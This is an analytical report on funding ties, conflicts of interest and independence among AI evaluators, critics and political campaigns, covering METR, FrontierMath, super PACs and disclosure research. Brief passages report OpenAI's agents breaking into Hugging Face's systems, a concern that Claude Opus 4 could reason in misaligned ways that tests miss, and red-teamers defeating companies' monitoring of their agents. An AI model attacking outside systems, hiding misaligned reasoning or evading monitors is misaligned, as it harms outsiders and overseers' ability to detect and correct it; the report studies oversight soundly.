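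To keep evaluators independent, the letter says AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. The rules allow ordinary fees. They also allow donors who own shares in these companies, provided the evaluator discloses and deals with any conflict. Many of the signatories run organisations that test AI, so they would gain work and influence if companies followed their advice. But the signatories also include critics of the industry, such as Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, and most of the conditions would make an evaluator harder for companies to control.

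The consultancy Accenture may meet Anthropic's standard for independent evaluators but fail the Forum's, because of the rule about other business. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but in December 2025 the two companies announced a multi-year partnership to bring Claude to business customers, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Because Accenture helps to sell Claude, it has an interest in Claude looking safe.

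### Gaps in the Forum's standard

The letter recommends AEF-1, a standard and checklist that the Forum published in December 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that its checklist asks whether evaluators work for the company or its direct competitors *now*. Journals' rules also cover the previous few years. He gives three examples of what the question misses:

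| Evaluation | Tie | Why the question misses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic | The job had not started |
| Transluce's report on mental health, which covered OpenAI's GPT-4o | Co-author Luke Hewitt had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to GPT-4o's system card | The consulting had ended |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026, which covered OpenAI | Contributor Tom Cunningham had worked at OpenAI | He had left |

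The job talks are the most worrying of the three, because the evaluator could have lost a job offer by giving a harsh assessment. But METR disclosed this conflict even though the checklist allowed it, and Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosures section of METR's own report. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, so an honest evaluator would have to report all three ties. The gap matters most when an evaluator does only what the checklist requires.

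A tie to a company doesn't indicate whether someone might lean for or against it. Cunningham, for example, is the economist who left OpenAI complaining that it was hard to publish high-quality research there. There is at least as much reason to worry that he might be too harsh on OpenAI as that he might favour it.

Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 forbids the company under test from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't expressly forbid that company's competitors from doing so. Goodfire, a start-up that studies the internals of models, agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI's models. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. There is no sign that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose that.

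Other bodies have broader and much shorter rules. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI has 40 members, who review research for governments. The General Assembly's August 2025 resolution on the panel requires them to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and allows no more than two members with the same affiliation. A similar limit on shared donors would address the problem in Bak-Coleman's map more directly than any question about individual staff.

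### What would a reasonable outsider think?

METR's conflict of interest policy has a test for whether a conflict matters. Staff write down its full details and what the person with the conflict contributed, then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

This is a better test than a list of forbidden ties because it can cover situations that nobody thought to list, such as job talks. Bak-Coleman applies it to METR and its fellow Forum members by asking how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid the evaluators. The comparison is vivid, but it relies on readers' existing distrust of oil companies. METR's wording covers the staff who work on an assessment, while most of Bak-Coleman's map concerns donors and organisations. Leaving these out is a real gap in the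 policy, since a reasonable outsider might care more about who pays METR than about one employee's last job.

Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, and quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre where some AI company staff have desks. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Friendship may well influence people more than a distant donor does, and grant databases don't record it. Apart from these ties, Gyges objects that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

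METR's test is weak because its own staff have to imagine an outsider's view. To ask real outsiders instead, a pollster could show two random groups the same assessment, attach the full list of conflicts to only one group's copy, and ask readers whether they trust it. Detecting a fall in trust from 60% to 50% would take about 385 readers in each group. This would measure how disclosing the ties affects trust, but not whether the ties biased the assessment. METR's published work is better evidence on that question.

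### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Since 2025 METR has reviewed a series of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. METR (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, but thought Opus 4 could be doing misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. METR (2026) agreed in March that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but called several of the supporting claims weak. It said its confidence rested partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

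The harshest review came in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, again agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

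Anthropic had the right to veto this review and redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing, and that its feedback led only to small changes in wording and method and did not change their conclusions. The veto is still grade 4 evidence of control, because it let the company under review decide whether the public saw the result. Anthropic allowed a review this critical to appear five days after it announced METR's employee-like access, which is good evidence that neither side was simply trying to please the other.

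It is weaker evidence about METR's overall verdicts, because METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all these reviews. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a cybersecurity blogger, notes that Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", so METR's rating rose along with the company's. We would expect this if both were accurately tracking the risk from more capable models, but also if METR were reluctant to depart from Anthropic's verdict.

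A hypothetical calculation shows how the two kinds of evidence combine. Suppose a reader initially thinks METR is equally likely to be independent or captured, and that an independent evaluator has a 60% chance of publishing criticism as harsh as October's, compared with 20% for a captured one. The criticism then triples the odds that METR is independent. Suppose also that an independent evaluator would agree with each low-risk conclusion 90% of the time, and a captured one 99%. Four agreements multiply the odds by (0.90/0.99)⁴, or about 0.68, which leaves them at about 2 to 1, or a 67% chance that METR is independent. The agreements count only slightly against METR because the conclusions may well have been right. One public disagreement with a company's main conclusion would be much stronger evidence.

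In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

By then METR had much more access. This mattered because *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) had said in January that even the best outside assessments of AI lacked features standard in other industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. METR's October review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data and then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information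 that could help other AI developers. METR could freely state its overall conclusions, say that redactions had occurred, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Deeper access makes METR's conclusions better informed, but readers have to take more of them on trust. METR's independence therefore matters more than when anyone could check its reasoning.

### Redwood Research and OpenAI's four assessors

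After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which Stan reports relies on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The grant may be one year's share of the more than $70 million that Coefficient has committed to Redwood over two years.

Redwood's funding gives it little reason to protect OpenAI, because Coefficient's main donors were early investors in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. A suspicious reader might even expect Redwood to be too hard on OpenAI. A damning report on OpenAI would therefore show that Redwood can criticise the company that invited it in, but not that it would be as tough on Anthropic.

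Comparing METR's work on Anthropic and OpenAI is a more useful way to check for donor influence. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system and also found new vulnerabilities. Finding flaws at both companies counts against the idea that METR's donors have made it protect Anthropic. But because the systems were different, comparing the number of flaws found in each can't show whether METR tried equally hard on both.

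In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to assess its models from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

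The rule about employees could matter a great deal, because an employee who tells Apollo that managers ignored a failed test may be the only source for that fact, and OpenAI would decide whether to confirm it. Apollo's right to report a refusal partly remedies this, because several refusals on the same subject would be informative.

Goodfire's role looks more like consulting. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down. Rejecting that much money is good evidence that its founders value their independence, but they might still hope for another such approach.

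These agreements could also have provided grade 2 evidence on whether fees make evaluators lenient, but OpenAI gave each evaluator a different question, so differences in their findings could reflect the questions rather than the fees. If OpenAI asked two evaluators paid by donors and two that charge fees to assess the same model for the same danger, readers could compare their conclusions. One round with only four evaluators would prove little, but the results would become informative if companies did this for every major model.

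### FrontierMath

An evaluator can also write a test that companies run on their own models. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of hundreds of very hard, mostly secret mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch updated its paper the same day to acknowledge that OpenAI had supported the project.

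Many of the mathematicians had not known this, and the late disclosure caused an argument on the internet forum LessWrong in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train models on them.

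The contract is grade 4 evidence that OpenAI controlled what Epoch could say about its funding, but it doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, lower than in OpenAI's December test. The public version was a different model from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI had let its model use more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems. Some people took the lower score as proof that OpenAI's result was false, but any of these differences could explain much of the gap.

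Epoch had already published a fuller account of the arrangement in late January 2025. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch was preparing a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. When Epoch later released a harder set of problems, it disclosed that OpenAI had paid for them, and again held some back.

Held-back problems are more useful than a promise, because a model trained on the solutions its developer has should do worse on problems whose solutions the developer never had. But they can reveal only fairly large differences. If a model solves 25% of 250 problems that OpenAI has seen in full and 10% of the 50 held-back problems, the 15-point gap is about three times its standard error and would be hard to attribute to chance. A gap between 25% and 18% would be only slightly larger than its standard error, so a modest unfair advantage could go unnoticed.

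## Funding behind critics of AI risk claims and behind political campaigns

People who doubt warnings about AI often ask who funds the groups that issue them, and it is just as fair to ask who funds the doubters. The doubters have little in common. Shortly before Anthropic's planned share offering, many of the company's critics signed the "MisAnthropic Statement", which accuses it of using "safety branding" while racing to build a technology it calls dangerous. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, reports that the signatories range from accelerationists, who want AI developed faster, to safety advocates and ethicists, and that the wording is vague enough for almost anyone to sign. No single financial interest could explain all those signatures. The signatures are also weak evidence of how dangerous AI is, because people can distrust Anthropic for exaggerating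 the danger or for adding to it.

### Who the critics are

Investors and companies that oppose regulation have the most obvious financial interest. Andreessen Horowitz and Craft Ventures, the firm David Sacks founded, own stakes in AI start-ups that might have to comply with new rules. They mostly spend their own money, so checking what they own can reveal their interest.

Academics who study AI's present harms, such as biased hiring software, rely more on foundations and public grants. After leaving Google, Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur. Both later joined the Humanity AI pledge. These academics gain if donors and politicians worry more about present harms than about future catastrophes. But many want strict rules for AI companies, which sets them against the investors.

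Some of these academics argue that talk of extinction distracts the public from harm that companies are already doing. Work on extinction would resemble the tobacco industry's distraction research if a funder had paid for it because it drew attention away from present harms. Proving that would require documents showing the funder's motive. The argument could still be right without such proof, since one subject can crowd out another even if nobody planned it.

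Other researchers doubt catastrophic risk on technical grounds. In a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, a nonprofit research centre, argued that AI is not an existential threat. Meta stood to gain if people believed this. Mitchell's employer had no obvious stake, so working for an AI company can't be the only reason people hold the view. LeCun has since left Meta to found a start-up that is pursuing a different kind of AI from today's chatbots, so he now stands to gain if people think chatbots are a dead end. The psychologist Gary Marcus also doubts the technology behind chatbots, yet he urged the US Senate in 2023 to regulate AI much more strictly.

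Some critics have no known funder. They may have none, or it may not have been found, and they may also earn money from an audience that enjoys the criticism. Other critics have donors but argue mainly about other people's ties. Foundation for Freedom Online, for example, asks its readers for donations. Its report *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacks METR because METR's chief executive has advocated open borders and because METR works with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half of its money from the US government. The chief executive's views on immigration have no bearing on METR's tests. The link to RAND is grade 1 evidence, and weak even for that grade, because it is unclear which conclusion about AI the government would be paying for.

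### Where the campaign money came from

Political campaign funding is easier to trace because American political committees must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) covers the super PAC's first months, from August to December 2025. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each, and the AI company Perplexity gave $100,000. These contributions total $50.1 million, about half the amount that press reports associated with the launch.

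The lines of the filing add up to $75.1 million, but that sum counts the Andreessen Horowitz gift twice, once under the firm and once under its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The true total happened to reach the same amount in February 2026, when the two founders gave another $12.5 million each, according to Citation Needed, a project that tracks political spending by technology companies. Ron Conway, whom the press had named as a founding donor, gave the network $500,000 through his firm.

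Hashim and Irwin report that Brockman later withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. Records from November still list $25 million from the Brockmans, so the withdrawn donation was presumably a second one that was never paid.

The super PAC bought no election advertising directly in 2025. It gave $10 million to other political committees, so adding that amount to those committees' spending counts the same money twice. The network runs one committee for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission.

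Public First, which favours regulation, also has one group for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans, Defending Our Values. Anthropic gave $40 million to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

Anthropic stipulated that its gifts to Public First could not be spent on elections, but a gift with that restriction can still free up other money for them. Suppose a group has $10 million and plans to spend $6 million on research and lobbying and $4 million on elections. A company then gives it $6 million that it may not use for elections. The group can pay for all its research and lobbying with the gift and move its own $6 million to campaigns, which raises its election spending from $4 million to $10 million without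 breaking the rule. Finding out whether anything similar happened at Public First would require the nonprofit's accounts from before and after the gifts.

| Camp | Main known donors | What it wants | Reported election spending to 6 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future and its allies | Andreessen and Horowitz ($25M each), the Brockmans ($25M) | One federal law that overrides state rules | $27.9M |
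| Public First and its allies | Anthropic ($40M to the nonprofit), Amodei, AI company staff, the cryptocurrency founder Chris Larsen | Binding rules for the most advanced AI | $44.4M, together with the populists |
| Populist groups, such as Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI industry employees, a teachers' union, a professors' association, Democratic donors | Less power for AI companies, and candidates who refuse their money | Included above |

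By these figures from Gage, the camps that favour regulation outspent the industry's side by about 1.6 to 1. But the totals are rough. Three weeks earlier, Hashim and Irwin had put Leading the Future's spending higher, at $28.4 million. Cumulative spending can't fall, so the counts must follow different rules or contain errors. Citation Needed gives a third, undated figure of $37.6 million.

A donor's employer is also a poor guide to which side the donor supports. OpenAI's president is one of Leading the Future's largest donors, while some OpenAI employees gave to Dream NYC, a group allied with Public First.

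### What the money bought

According to Sledge, the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing him. If both figures are right, the side supporting him spent about $13 million, and he still lost. The industry's donors had helped defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

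After that, the super PACs became cautious. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election, and Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered.

All 10 general election candidates targeted by the populist groups lost. The groups' lists add up to 11 because Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is on two of them. Nine of the 10 were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Leading the Future had backed two of them, so those two results are counted both as populist victories and as industry defeats. Gage rightly warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing.

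Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) compares all this spending with that of oil and drug companies. The center, which wants tighter limits on money in elections, calculates that AI companies, their leaders and their investors have given more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits, and argues that this drowns out ordinary voters. But the total combines money from Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz, even though they backed opposite policies. Voters were also not drowned out on the local issue they cared about most, since they voted against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The center's concern about secrecy is better founded, because well under half of the $180 million can have been reported as election spending.

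Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation. A watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules. If a committee's filing lists only a new corporation, readers can't see which firms ultimately received the money or what they did for it.

These filings are grade 4 evidence of intent to influence elections, which neither side hides, but they don't show that anyone's statements about AI risk are insincere. Investors would have reason to fund Leading the Future whether they think the risk is small or don't care about it, and Anthropic could fund Public First out of concern, self-interest or both.

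### Groups that keep their donors secret

Innovation Council Action, which campaigns against AI regulation, does not disclose its donors. It launched in March 2026, pledging to spend $100 million on the midterms. *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the group set up a political committee that dissolved without raising or spending any money.

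Hashim found a Utah company filing that names the group's three directors. Two are the president and chief operating officer of Craft Ventures, and the third appears to be a consultant who manages Vice President JD Vance's relations with donors. Craft said that it "is not a donor or involved in the group" and that its employees may serve on nonprofit boards in their personal capacity. The filing is good grade 1 evidence of a tie to Sacks's firm, but directors aren't necessarily donors. The group has also repeated Sacks's warnings about regulatory capture, though it could have taken them from his public posts.

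Some groups pay other people to make their case. In May 2026, Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video, as Obsolete recounts. The client, Build American AI, is a nonprofit linked to the donors behind Leading the Future, and it wanted videos that presented China's progress in AI as a threat. A staff member at one agency said the goal was to shift public debate. This is grade 4 evidence of what the campaign intended. The agency had sent the offer to Lorenz, who reports on paid influencers, so it can't have checked very carefully whether recipients were sympathetic.

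A larger investigation, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, found more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles favourable to the AI industry. Some of the articles defended chip sales to China and others attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts did not mention payment, but one did, and it named Build American AI. Other campaigns shared connections with Innovation Council Action. Shared links and similar phrases don't prove payment, because they can also spread between people who simply agree. Model Republic has put its data online, so others can check the pattern.

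Undisclosed donors can fund either side. Public First Action is also a nonprofit, so it may have donors that outsiders don't know about, even though Anthropic's gifts are known.

### Ten thousand posts attacking AI safety advocates

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a series of posts that received 173 million views in under three weeks. A wave of attacks on AI safety advocates followed. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) examines whether the attacks were spontaneous.

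Johnston searched X for keywords and, with help from AI tools, collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts promoting the criticism. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack and plotted how often each appeared per day. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult", some connected AI safety to the "woke left", and others criticised METR or argued that existing liability law could replace regulation. Versions of all these arguments had long circulated, but each became much more common after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown.

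Johnston concluded that accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and political operatives had produced and amplified much of the backlash. These accounts included Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz and the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. He also found that people with no known industry ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, posted heavily, as did a few critics on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who dismiss safety fears as industry hype.

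The analysis is good evidence that people with a stake in AI joined the backlash, but much weaker evidence that they drove it, because Johnston studied dozens of accounts that he had picked for promoting it. Suppose 40 industry-linked accounts each post 50 attacks and 4,000 unconnected people each post two. The linked accounts have written 2,000 of the 10,000 posts, or 20%, but a researcher who looks only at accounts with at least 20 posts would find that they wrote 100%. Counting posts could also understate their influence, since the White House reaches far more people than most of those 4,000 would. A random sample of all posts on the subject, weighted by views, would address both problems.

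A sudden rise in responses isn't good evidence of coordination either, because Coxon's posts gave everyone the same thing to react to on the same day. Near-identical wording within minutes, or new phrases that consistently started with paid accounts, would be better evidence. AI tools can also misread sarcasm, or collect a post that quotes an attack in order to reject it. Checking a few hundred randomly chosen posts by hand would show how often these errors occurred.

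Johnston's categories also mix smears with ordinary arguments. They include calling people a cult, which doesn't address their claims, and the question of whether liability law is enough, which is a serious policy issue. Critics with no apparent sympathy for the AI industry have also questioned METR's independence, and Johnston's count can't be used to separate their kind of objection from insults.

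Johnston runs the Midas Project, the advocacy group that publishes Model Republic. The group pushes for closer scrutiny of AI companies, so it has a stake in showing that opponents of regulation are running a campaign. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed the group during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, and Johnston said publicly that Musk did not fund it. The group's tax returns and the grant lists of AI safety donors are the places to look for who does. Johnston acknowledges that many well-funded groups are also trying to spread warnings about AI, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

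### Google Academics Inc.

An investigation into who funds research can itself serve its own funder's interests. In July 2017 Campaign for Accountability, a nonprofit watchdog, published *Google Academics Inc.*, which listed 329 public policy papers with some link to Google funding. Oracle had admitted in 2016 that it was funding the group's work on Google. At the time, Oracle was suing Google for billions of dollars over its use of Oracle's Java software.

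The list used a broad definition of a link. It included authors who had no Google grant but worked at an institution that had one, and some academics complained that Google had never paid them. An author whose colleague had a Google grant might reasonably have seen nothing to disclose.

Oracle's money probably influenced the choice of target, since nobody sent reporters a matching list of academics with links to Oracle. The money didn't make any entry on the original list false, and readers could check each one.

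The same applies to the maps and counts used in the debate about AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt has mapped the donors who worry about extinction, and Johnston has done the same for the people who attack them. Transformer, the newsletter that runs the tracker behind Gage's election figures, belongs to a journalism nonprofit that has taken grants from Open Philanthropy. Anyone can check its figures against official filings, but its funding may affect which groups it investigates most closely.

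### How to tell manufactured doubt from honest disagreement

Proving that people manufactured doubt about a finding requires showing that the finding was well supported at the time, and that those people knew this or didn't care. Historians can show both for cigarettes. The evidence that smoking caused lung cancer was overwhelming by 1969, when Brown & Williamson's proposal called doubt "our product".

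Research has not established whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. The AI researchers who answered one version of AI Impacts' question about this gave a median probability of 5%, and their answers varied enormously. Someone who puts the chance near zero or at 90% disagrees with many experts but isn't denying an established result.

Narrower claims about past events can be checked against the record. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face's systems. A company would be manufacturing doubt if it told the public that no AI agent had ever attacked outsiders' computers while its own security team was circulating reports of such attacks. When President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", he was talking about the future, so no record of past events can refute him. But the word also implies that the people who warn about AI don't believe what they say. The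 evidence is against this, since Ilya Sutskever wrote privately about the danger in 2016, long before OpenAI had a product to advertise.

Four signs help when the documents are missing:

| What to check | Suggests manufactured doubt | Suggests honest disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private statements | The speaker accepts in private what he disputes in public | He says much the same in both |
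| Predictions | He avoids saying anything that events could refute | He commits himself and admits it when he is wrong |
| Standard of proof | He demands certainty about harms but not about benefits | He asks for the same evidence of both |
| Sponsor | He hides who is paying | He names the sponsor |

The private statements matter most because they come closest to showing what the speaker believed. The other signs are only suggestive, since an honest person can be evasive or forget a disclosure, and a careful propagandist can disclose everything.

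LeCun's record shows how predictions can help readers judge whether a critic is sincere. In January 2022 he said that a model trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He was wrong, as chatbots could soon answer questions like that. But someone who merely wanted to spread doubt would have had little reason to make a claim so easy to refute.

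An honest sceptic should then become less sure. Suppose he was 90% confident that such models can't learn how the physical world works, and thought they had a 5% chance of passing this test if he was right and a 60% chance if he was wrong. Once they pass, his odds fall from 9:1 to 0.75:1 (9 × 0.05/0.60), so he should be about 43% confident. If he kept saying "90%" after several failed predictions like this, readers would have good reason to discount his opinion, though he might be stubborn rather than dishonest.

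All of this applies equally to people who warn about AI. A campaigner would be manufacturing alarm if they told the public that extinction was nearly certain while privately putting the chance at 1%, or if they kept moving the date of a predicted disaster without admitting that the earlier date had passed.

Cases are hardest to judge when a cynical funder pays a sincere critic. A campaign can manufacture doubt by paying only honest critics who already share its views, so readers have to judge the funder and the critic separately. Letters that show why the funder paid can't show that the critic was insincere or that her argument was wrong.

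### Grading the evidence about critics and campaigns

Investors who oppose regulation stand to gain the most. Academics and technical sceptics stand to gain the least money, though they gain grants or reputation if people accept their view. For all of them, the evidence that money shaped what they say about AI risk is at most grade 1. The known ties show who might have a motive, but other critics hold the same views without such ties, which is a reason not to assume that the motive explains those views.

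The evidence on control is better. Anthropic's ban on election spending is an example of a donor setting terms publicly, and Brockman's cancelled gift shows that a company's staff can restrain a donor. The offers to influencers involve more control, because the client decides on the message before hiring the speaker. The public has no comparable information about Innovation Council Action because its donors are unknown.

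The influencers on Model Republic's list would make a good test of whether funding changes what people say or goes to people who already agree. Researchers could find the first sponsored post by each of the 80 and match each of them with a similar influencer whom nobody appears to have paid. Coders who don't know who was paid would then read both groups' unsponsored posts about AI from before, during and after the campaign. Suppose attacks on AI safety groups rose from 5% to 20% of these posts among the paid influencers, and from 5% to 10% among the unpaid ones. The payments would then account for about 10 percentage points of the rise, which would be grade 3 evidence that the money changed what people said even in posts that weren't sponsored. If the share rose by the same amount in both groups, the campaign had probably hired people who already agreed with it.

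## Disclosure, firewalls and other safeguards

Many journals ask researchers to disclose who funded their work, and disclosure has become the most common safeguard against funders' influence. It takes little effort and gives readers a warning, but it doesn't block any influence by itself. It helps only if authors comply and someone then reads their work differently or turns down the money.

### Do authors comply?

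Compliance with disclosure rules is poor in technology research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that most of the disclosable ties behind prominent social media papers went unreported. Some authors named a company as their funder and then declared no competing interests. The researchers suspect that these authors don't think of the money as a conflict.

Many AI papers appear at conferences that don't require authors to declare conflicts of interest. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers from conferences and journals of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for research on computers and language. It found that 28% had at least one author with a company affiliation, with a peak of 36% in 2022. The association did not require a declaration, so the paper proposes a mandatory statement or tick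 box. Because the affiliations it counted were already printed on the papers, a statement would mainly add grants, consulting fees and shares, and nobody knows how many of those go undisclosed.

Required statements can also become boilerplate. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) examined a different kind of disclosure, authors' statements about their use of AI tools, at two conferences. Neither conference strictly enforces its policy. At one, 64% of submissions contained a statement, but 95 of those statements were identical.

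Summaries of research can leave out funding information even when the original papers disclose it well. *Reporting of financial conflicts of interest in meta-analyses of drug trials* reviewed meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, in leading medical journals and found that fewer than half reported who had funded the trials. A briefing for ministers that cites 50 AI papers is unlikely to do better. Gilmore and colleagues suggest a public database of authors' and editors' conflicts of interest, which would let readers look up a person without finding the original paper.

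### Does disclosure change what people do?

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from better-informed advisers. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to compensate. The advisers may have felt that the warning entitled them to exaggerate more, or they may have expected people to discount what they said.

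*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reported similar results with house prices. Sunita Sah repeated the work in 2019, and a database of replications lists her attempt as successful. But she found little or no evidence that disclosure made the people receiving advice less accurate, and she thought the original results showed little or none either. These experiments are therefore better evidence that disclosure fails to protect people than that it harms them.

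Another experiment did find harm. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes a game in which people chose between two rolls of a die, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers gained only if people picked the worse roll. When these advisers recommended it, 52% of people followed the advice if the adviser's interest was undisclosed, compared with 81% if the adviser disclosed it. Disclosure made people trust the advice less, but they felt awkward rejecting it because that would imply the adviser was corrupt. The effect shrank when people could choose in private, or when someone other than the adviser told them about the conflict. Someone reading an AI company's safety report at home can ignore it without offending anyone, but an official who meets the company's experts every week may feel this pressure.

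Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers have a reputation to protect or their audience can punish them. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that the effect depended on whether advisers thought their profession put clients or themselves first. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) object that the favourable experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection is a good one, because an evaluator who is too lenient with an AI company probably believes the verdict, and nobody can look up the true risk afterwards.

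Expert readers don't seem to react much to disclosures either. For *Effect of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019), a medical journal showed authors' disclosures to a random half of its reviewers. The trial covered 1,480 papers and 838 reviewers, who scored papers from 1 to 5:

| Papers | Reviewers saw disclosures | Reviewers did not | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
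| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 2.74 | 2.70 | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.14) |
| With declared conflicts | 2.96 | 2.85 | 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26) |

If reviewers had marked conflicted papers down, the difference in the bottom row would be negative. The interval includes a penalty of at most 0.05 points. Yet the reviewers said that conflicts mattered and that they could correct for them. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019) suggests that they had no clear guidance on how to do so. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* reports a trial in which mentioning industry funding made no clear difference to how credible Dutch psychiatrists found a study's abstract.

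Disclosure may have more effect on who accepts the money. In experiments with real payments, advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest often did so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. But this doesn't always happen. According to *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (2012), an editorial in *PLoS Medicine*, 57% of the experts responsible for one edition of American psychiatry's diagnostic manual had ties to drug companies. The share rose to nearly 70% for the next edition, which followed a new conflict of interest policy.

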